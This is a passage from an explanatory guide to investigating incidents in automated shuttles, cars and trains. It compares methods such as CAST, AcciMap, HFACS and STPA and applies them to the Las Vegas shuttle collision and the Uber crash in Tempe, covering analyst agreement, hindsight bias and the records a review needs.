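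People who lack a support often improvise, and this can leave evidence. The Las Vegas attendant had no horn to hand, so he struck the window with his palm, which activated a camera that recorded the crash. Repeated use of a control is another clue. In August 2024, firefighters rehearsed an evacuation from a driverless train in Sydney. MTS's *Electric Shock Incident* reproduces the train's log, which shows that somebody operated the emergency release at one door seven times in one minute. The release opens a door only after the control centre authorises it, which took about two more minutes. The repeated attempts suggest that the person had no clear sign that authorisation was pending. The company was investigating a firefighter's mild electric shock, and its list of follow-up actions does not mention the release's feedback.

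The supervisor may be the only source of information about an action they considered but gave up. The Las Vegas attendant, for example, told investigators that he had thought about moving the shuttle, and no log could have shown that he considered it. Interviewers should therefore ask what the supervisor wanted to do but could not before asking why they did what they did.

### How the main methods work

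Investigators can use several established methods to explain an incident from a record of events. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists HFACS, AcciMap and CAST among the four most widely used systems methods.

| Method | Takes in | Produces | Where a missing support fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB probable cause | Vehicle data, interviews, tests | A short statement of cause, often with recommendations | A contributing cause |
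| HFACS | A finished investigation report | Failures sorted into standard categories | The "technological environment" |
| AcciMap | Reports, and knowledge of the organisations involved | A map of decisions, from government down to equipment | Beside whoever could have provided it |
| CAST | The same, plus how the safety controls were meant to work | An explanation for each party, and recommendations | A missing control action or feedback link |
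| Perceptual Cycle Model | What a person expected, saw and did | A cycle for each person | Information that never reached the person |

NTSB investigators collect evidence and test possible explanations. In Las Vegas, they ruled out the truck driver's fatigue, health and drug use, and used a stand-in for the shuttle to check what he could see from his seat. The Board then states a probable cause and any contributing causes. It does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports from civil lawsuits for damages, which may make witnesses more willing to talk. The statement of cause is only two or three sentences long, so it has to leave out most of the explanation.

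The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) began in aviation. According to Shappell, in *A Human Error Approach to Aviation*, it builds on James Reason's model, in which an accident happens when gaps in several layers of defence line up. An analyst reads the investigation report, picks out each failure and assigns it to one of four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Each level has subcategories. Because the categories are fixed, a company can count them across a hundred incidents and might find that thirty involved a control in the wrong place.

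An AcciMap starts with a list of everyone who could have influenced the event, arranged by level. The analyst asks what each of them did or failed to do, writes the answers in boxes and draws arrows from causes to effects. The analyst then looks for a remedy at every level. Asking what people failed to do is useful for finding missing supports, but the method has no checklist to prompt the analyst to consider specific ones.

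Nancy Leveson of MIT developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) and described it in *Engineering a Safer World*. It uses her accident model, STAMP, which treats accidents as failures to control a hazard. Components can all work properly and still interact dangerously. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who can command whom and what information comes back. For each party, the analyst then records its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions or omissions, what it believed, and the circumstances that made its behaviour seem reasonable.

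A 2006 plane crash in Lexington, Kentucky, shows why this method suits incidents in which a support was missing. A Comair jet took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 people died. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* presents an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. Construction had changed the taxi route, and the crew's chart didn't show the change. The airport faxed a notice to the airline, which didn't pass it on because it relied on the airport's recorded broadcast for such notices. The controller left it out of the broadcast. Nelson's diagram shows several places where the missing information could have reached the pilots. An analysis of the cockpit alone would have found that they failed to check their runway.

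The Perceptual Cycle Model works on a smaller scale. It comes from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who argued that people's expectations direct what they look at and do, and that what they find then updates those expectations. The analyst goes through the event moment by moment, noting what the person expected, what they did and what information they received, and looks for the point where their expectations stopped matching the situation. In *Driver error or designer error*, Banks, Plant and Stanton applied a team version of the model to the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016. In Las Vegas, the truck driver expected the shuttle to leave him room and looked elsewhere, and he received no information that corrected this expectation. The model explains his behaviour well, but not why Keolis left the controller in storage.

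### Eight methods applied to the Tempe crash

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, *Safety Science*, 2019) applied eight methods to the Uber crash. Besides AcciMap, HFACS and CAST, these included a fault tree, which works backwards from the crash through the conditions that combined to produce it. STEP puts each party's actions on a timeline. Bow-Tie places threats on one side of a hazard and consequences on the other. FRAM traces how ordinary variations in linked functions can combine to cause an accident, and EAST-BN maps networks of people, tasks and information and marks the points that performed badly.

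All eight analyses noted that Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking, but they differed on other factors. The table covers the written descriptions that accompany the diagrams.

| Method | No alert to the operator | Operator's competing tasks | Missing rules or standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | No | Yes | Yes |
| CAST | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fault tree | Yes | Yes | No |
| HFACS | No | Yes | No |
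| FRAM | Yes | No | No |
| EAST-BN | Yes | No | No |
| Bow-Tie | No | No | No |
| STEP | No | No | No |

Every method found the safeguard that somebody had switched off, but only four found the alert that came too late to help. Switching something off is an action that a person takes for a reason, so it is easier to notice than an alert that nobody provided. Only EAST-BN also noted that the car did not monitor whether the operator was alert.

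An HFACS analysis can identify a missing alert. The alert would have fitted in the category for the technological environment, where Stanton and colleagues put the disabled braking. One team carried out all eight analyses, once each, on one crash, so the differences between their results may come from the analysts as much as from the methods.

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap for British road crash investigations. Their AcciMap included 19 parties and 39 decisions, actions and events, and produced 21 possible recommendations, including a second driver and a second set of controls. But they chose the method using scores based on expert judgement, as the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) states. Some of the scoring criteria came from Jens Rasmussen, whose work is also the basis of AcciMap, and they acknowledge that its good scores on those criteria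 are unsurprising.

The quality of the facts probably mattered more than the choice of method. Stanton and colleagues had only NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage, and none of their eight analyses mentions the one-second suppression of braking that NTSB described later. They also attributed the disabling of Volvo's system to worries about erratic braking, but the final investigation found that the reasons were radar interference and conflicting brake commands. A company with only a day's worth of evidence should gather more before it diagrams the incident.

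### How far analysts agree

If two competent analysts reach different conclusions from the same evidence, readers should be cautious about both conclusions. Stanton and colleagues found little or no published evidence of reliability for most of the methods. They thought AcciMap depended more on the analyst's judgement because it lacks standard categories.

Standard categories don't guarantee agreement either. The developers of HFACS reported good agreement between trained coders, but Olsen and Shorrock (2010) conducted three field studies of an Australian military version at an air traffic control unit and found that coders often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier codings. The results may conflict because the versions, training and incidents differed, so a company should measure agreement among its own staff.

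Simple percentages can hide disagreement about rare causes. Suppose two analysts each review the same 40 incidents and each finds a missing support in eight, but only four are the same incidents. They agree on those four and on the 28 where neither found one, which is 80 percent. But two people who each said "missing support" for a random fifth of the incidents would agree 68 percent of the time by chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

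κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example κ is 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The analysts should work separately, keep their first answers and then discuss the eight incidents on which they differed, which may be more useful than the score.

Analysts also disagree about whether a person had time to act. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver would have avoided the Uber crash. Green disputes this in *Death By Uber Part 2*, arguing that the police tested sight distance badly, misread the research on reaction times and wrongly applied data from ordinary drivers to someone supervising an automated car. His last objection is strong, because the takeover studies suggest that supervising changes how people respond. It makes any single figure for the operator's reaction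 time doubtful, but it doesn't show that the crash was unavoidable, since NTSB also thought an attentive operator had time to act.

### CAST applied to the Las Vegas collision

Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory* summarises Leveson's handbook in five steps. The analyst assembles the basic facts, models the control structure, examines each party, looks for flaws in the structure as a whole and makes recommendations.

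In the Las Vegas incident, the hazard is a stationary shuttle in the path of a vehicle whose driver doesn't realise how close the shuttle is. The safety constraint is that somebody must be able to stop that vehicle or move the shuttle out of its way. As in Lexington, no equipment failed. The shuttle stopped 3 metres from the truck, as its makers intended, and the truck's brakes worked.

| Who controls whom | Control action | Feedback | Gap |
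|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA and Nevada control Keolis | Permits with conditions | Applications and incident reports | NTSB describes no check of how fast an attendant could reach the controller |
| Keolis controls the attendant | Training, and policy on manual mode | Supervision and reports | NTSB describes no drill in fetching the controller |
| Navya controls the shuttle's behaviour | Software settings, such as the stopping distance | Live data and video in Lyon | Remote staff could watch but not safely drive |
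| Attendant controls the shuttle | Emergency stop, handheld controller | The view outside and the shuttle's movement | Controller in storage |
| Attendant warns the truck driver | Waving, striking the window, horn | The truck's movement | Horn out of reach, and no sign that the driver had noticed |

The attendant and the truck driver were each relying on the other to prevent the collision. The attendant's behaviour makes sense given what he believed. He thought the driver could see the shuttle in the right-hand mirror, so he had reason to expect the truck to stop. He also understood that manual mode was not for emergencies. The driver knew the shuttle was automated, had watched it on test runs on another street, and expected it to keep a reasonable distance.

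Keolis's conduct is harder to explain, because its policy on manual mode conflicted with its assurance to NHTSA. Perhaps different people wrote the two statements, or perhaps the company was thinking only of slow manoeuvres around parked cars. NTSB's report does not settle this. A full CAST analysis would require interviewing Keolis managers and asking Navya's engineers why they chose 3 metres and whether they had considered reversing vehicles.

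Nevada's application form required Keolis to affirm that the vehicle could alert its operator to take control if the technology failed. No technology failed in Las Vegas, so the form addressed a different problem, and a truthful answer would not have revealed the weakness. NHTSA required Keolis to report crashes and near misses within 24 hours, which was a better source of feedback but could help only after something had gone wrong.

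Apparently nobody was responsible for keeping other vehicles from hitting a stationary shuttle. Everyone treated stopping as the safe outcome. The recommendations follow from this flaw in the overall structure.

| To | Recommendation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Navya | Put a horn button beside each emergency stop | Time attendants from every place they stand |
| Navya | Alert the attendant when a tracked vehicle keeps approaching a stationary shuttle | Count useful and needless alerts over a month |
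| Keolis | Have attendants wear the controller, and drill them in sounding the horn | Run unannounced drills |
| The city | Tell delivery companies where the shuttle runs and how close it stops | Ask drivers on the route |
| NHTSA | Require measured reach times with each application | Repeat a sample of the measurements |

Keolis's new rule about the controller dealt with one gap but did not address the shuttle's stopping distance or the truck driver's expectations. The NTSB's brief contains no recommendations. Several explanations in this analysis are inferences from a 16-page report, so the gaps in the table are as much questions to ask as findings.

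### A test for calling an absent support a cause

CAST can produce a long list of missing supports, and some of them would have made no difference. A reviewer can test each one by answering four questions.

1. What action would the support have allowed?
2. Did the time budget leave room for that action?
3. Given what the person knew at the time, did they have reason to take it?
4. How would the outcome probably have changed?

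The test gives different answers for supports that look similar.

| Missing support | Action | Enough time? | Reason to act? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horn within reach, Las Vegas | Warn the truck driver | Yes, several seconds to spare | Yes, he was already waving | No collision |
| Manual controls within reach, Las Vegas | Back the shuttle away | Doubtful | Yes, but policy discouraged it | Uncertain |
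| Alert when the car predicted a collision, Tempe | Brake | No, a tenth of a second | Yes | Little change |
| Alert when the car kept reclassifying the pedestrian, Tempe | Brake | Just enough | Yes | A slower impact or none |
| Stop button beside the technician, Miami | Stop the train | Marginal | Only if someone had told him to watch for a missed stop | Uncertain |

On this test, the missing horn is more plausibly a cause of the Las Vegas collision than the missing means of driving the shuttle, even though NTSB named manual control in its statement of cause. In the Tempe case, a reviewer who cites the car's lack of an early alert also has to say when the alert would have sounded and what would have triggered it.

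Average times can mislead in answering the second question, because people and trucks vary. Under the earlier assumptions, an attendant fetching the controller from an unlocked compartment would have stopped the truck after 11.5 seconds on average, half a second too late. If the time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, he would still have had about a 40 percent chance of stopping it in time. With the controller round his neck, the average would have been 6 seconds and the chance more than 99 percent.

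The last question also needs a probability. Suppose that, with a horn within reach, the attendant would have sounded it 90 percent of the time, and the driver would have stopped for it 70 percent of the time. The horn would have prevented the collision in 63 percent of cases, so "would probably have prevented" is fair. If the shuttle was already sounding its horn automatically, the driver might have responded to the attendant's horn only 40 percent of the time, which lowers the figure to 36 percent. A careful reviewer would then write "might have prevented". These percentages are guesses, but writing them down lets a colleague object to a specific one.

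More than one missing support might have prevented the same incident. In the Las Vegas shuttle collision, a horn might have helped, and so might pressing the emergency stop halfway through the shuttle's approach. The reviewer doesn't have to decide which mattered more in that incident. It makes more sense to fix the one that would help in the most other situations.

HPOG's *Investigation Toolkit* has a good model for writing up the result, because its example shows what was missing, why the person acted as he did and whom to ask for a remedy. An operator put a hand into a running pipe cutter because he believed that lifting the guard cut the power, as it had on machines he knew. The finding also records that the machine had no safety interlock, that the buyers had not noticed this and that no purchasing policy required one.

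### Hindsight and the aid that can always be named

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in the 1970s by giving people accounts of historical events. Those who learned how an event ended rated that ending as more likely and thought they would have foreseen it. Dekker points out in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators almost always know more about an accident than the people caught up in it did.

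A reviewer of the Las Vegas video knows which truck will hit the shuttle, but the attendant saw it as one of many vehicles he had to share the street with, and the automation was slowing down for it. Adaptive Capacity Labs makes a similar point about the Asiana pilots who crashed on landing in San Francisco in 2013. They intervened too late because, as far as they could tell, the aircraft was doing what they expected.

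Reviewers can also mistake the order of events. One Las Vegas passenger said the truck driver "can't see this" about 5 seconds after the collision, if the two recordings of the incident started together. The remark comes 11 seconds into the recording from inside the shuttle, and the crash comes 6 seconds into the recording from the same device's outward-facing camera. A reviewer who missed this order might take the remark for a warning that the attendant ignored.

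A company can reduce the bias by showing the recording to people who don't know how it ends. It could mix the approach to the truck with nine uneventful clips, stop each one at the same stage and ask ten attendants when they would have intervened. If only two would have pressed the button earlier than the Las Vegas attendant did, his timing was normal, and a better rule or alert would help more than retraining him.

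Dekker also argues, in a chapter called *They Should Have …*, that counterfactuals about what people could or should have done only seem to explain what they did. The four-question test is also counterfactual, so the objection applies to it. But the test predicts the effect of a design change ("with a horn on the wall, he could have warned the driver") rather than judging a person ("he should have used the horn"), and anyone who recommends a remedy has to make such a prediction. Dekker's warning still matters for the third question, which the reviewer must answer from what the supervisor knew, not from what the investigation later found.

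A harder objection is that after any collision, an inventive reviewer can describe a missing device that would have prevented that particular collision, such as a sensor for trucks reversing into alleys. The four questions don't exclude such devices, because a device designed around a known accident will easily satisfy them.

A reviewer can also look for evidence from before the event that somebody thought the support necessary. The evidence is clear for Las Vegas, because Keolis had told the regulator that attendants would be in a position to take control. It is also clear for the braking that was disabled in Tempe, because Volvo had fitted it at the factory. A support that nobody had considered may still be a good idea, but the reviewer should present it as an improvement and not as a cause that someone neglected.

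The other check is what the aid would have done on all the trips without an incident. According to the NTSB, the Las Vegas shuttle ran for 1,515 hours during its year of service. An alarm for approaching vehicles that sounded needlessly once an hour would have given about 1,500 false alarms, and attendants would have stopped listening to it. A horn button on the wall would have required nothing from them on those trips.

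### Finding the gap before service begins

Hazard analysis lets a company look for missing supports before anyone gets hurt. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) did this for driverless delivery vans in a depot in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*. They checked each function the system needs against four guide phrases: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. One of the eight hazards they identified was "Emergency stop unavailable", which could result in a collision with a pedestrian.

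They then rated the risk under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, by how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how well someone could control it. From least to most strict, the ratings are QM, which requires only normal quality management, and then A, B, C and D.

| Situation | Rating for having an emergency stop available at all times |
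|---|---|
| Below 10 mph, people kept out | QM |
| 10 to 25 mph, people kept out | A |
| 10 to 25 mph, people free to walk anywhere | C |

The same missing button can therefore be a minor or serious problem, depending on the setting. A shuttle travelling at 25 km/h (16 mph) on a public street is most similar to the last row, but its makers would need their own analysis because it also carries passengers and a supervisor.

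A hazard can be listed but have the wrong numbers attached to it. Pandey and colleagues require a van to stop if it loses contact with the depot's computers for more than 3 seconds. They chose this limit because the van's sensors reach 10 metres, and they calculated that it travels that far in 3 seconds at 15 mph. It actually travels 20 metres. The limit should be 1.5 seconds, and even that leaves no room for braking. A second person checking the arithmetic could catch this error before service begins.

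Guide phrases also work only on functions that somebody has listed. If the designers of a shuttle never list "warn other drivers", nobody will ask what happens when the horn is out of reach. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on the same accident model as CAST, reduces this problem by starting from the accidents to be prevented. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) describes how the analyst identifies accidents and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions and then looks for their causes. Leveson stresses in *STPA Handbook* that STPA covers unsafe interactions between components that have not failed.

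A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For an emergency stop, they look like this:

| How it is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The attendant cannot reach the button |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong situation | The shuttle stops on a level crossing |
| It comes too early or too late | The attendant tries the wrong button first |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A passenger resets the button while someone is under the shuttle |

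Anyone applying the first row to the Las Vegas shuttle before the service opened would have considered what happens if a vehicle approaches the stationary shuttle and the attendant doesn't sound the horn. One possible cause is that the controller is in storage, which leads to a requirement to keep a horn within reach. This example is easy to construct after the collision. An analysis that a company finished beforehand and later compared with its incidents would be better evidence.

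That comparison is worth making in every review. If the earlier analysis missed the scenario, the analysts need a better method of finding scenarios, and if they found it but chose a weak remedy, they need to improve the remedy. Henderson adds that the system may have changed since the analysis, as it did in Miami when a technician installed the jumper wire.

A May 2025 thesis listed by MIT PSAS, the university's group for this work, also uses the method in a hazard analysis of automated high-speed rail. U.S. regulators don't yet require anything similar for road tests. After the Tempe crash, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing, and that NHTSA evaluate them. BTW Media (2026) reported that those recommendations were still open in July 2026.

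### The records a review needs

The four-question test depends on timing, so the records must show what the supervisor could see, what they tried to do and how the vehicle responded.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Every control press, including those with no effect | Whether the supervisor tried to act, and with which control |
| The mode, and every change of mode | Whether a press meant what the supervisor thought |
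| What the automation detected and planned, with alerts it gave or suppressed | When a better alert could have sounded |
| Gaze, posture and position in the cabin | Whether the supervisor saw the problem and could reach the control |
| Where portable controls were | Whether a controller was in the hand or in storage |
| Cabin sound, radio and intercom traffic | Who warned whom, and who was waiting for an answer |
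| Software version, procedures and training in force that day | What the supervisor had reason to expect |

Records of button presses that had no effect are especially valuable and easy to lose. If a shuttle records only accepted commands, an attendant who pressed the horn button five times in the wrong mode will appear in the log never to have tried. A sensor in the controller's holder is a cheap way to record when somebody takes the controller out. Radio recordings matter because an operator who is waiting for permission can look inattentive. In Washington, the timing of two calls to a supervisor who was not yet on duty helps explain why an operator passed a signal.

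The video and control log clocks have to match. If the video runs one second ahead, a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h appears 7 metres from where it was when the attendant pressed the button. In Miami, where the time to act may have been as short as 1.7 seconds, a one-second error could change the conclusion about whether a stop button would have helped. The Sydney log gives times only to the minute, which was enough to show that the person used the door release repeatedly, but not how long they waited between attempts.

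The recording must also start early enough. In Las Vegas, the shuttle stopped 11 seconds before the crash, but the camera that the attendant triggered captured sound only from about 6 seconds before it. The shuttle's own cameras recorded no sound. Nobody can tell from these recordings whether the shuttle sounded its horn in the first 5 seconds after it stopped. Knowing this would help to show whether the truck driver had already ignored a horn. Saving at least a minute of recording before any emergency stop, collision or sudden blow would cover most of the events described here.

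Getting access to the data can also be a problem. After a Tesla hit a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the manufacturer gave investigators the car's event data, logs and camera images, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). A small shuttle company may not get the cooperation a federal agency can expect, so it should secure the right to its own data, and the software to read it, in the purchase contract.

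Companies should keep some records of uneventful trips too. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether an attendant who took 4 seconds to press a button was unusually slow or whether everyone takes that long from that seat.
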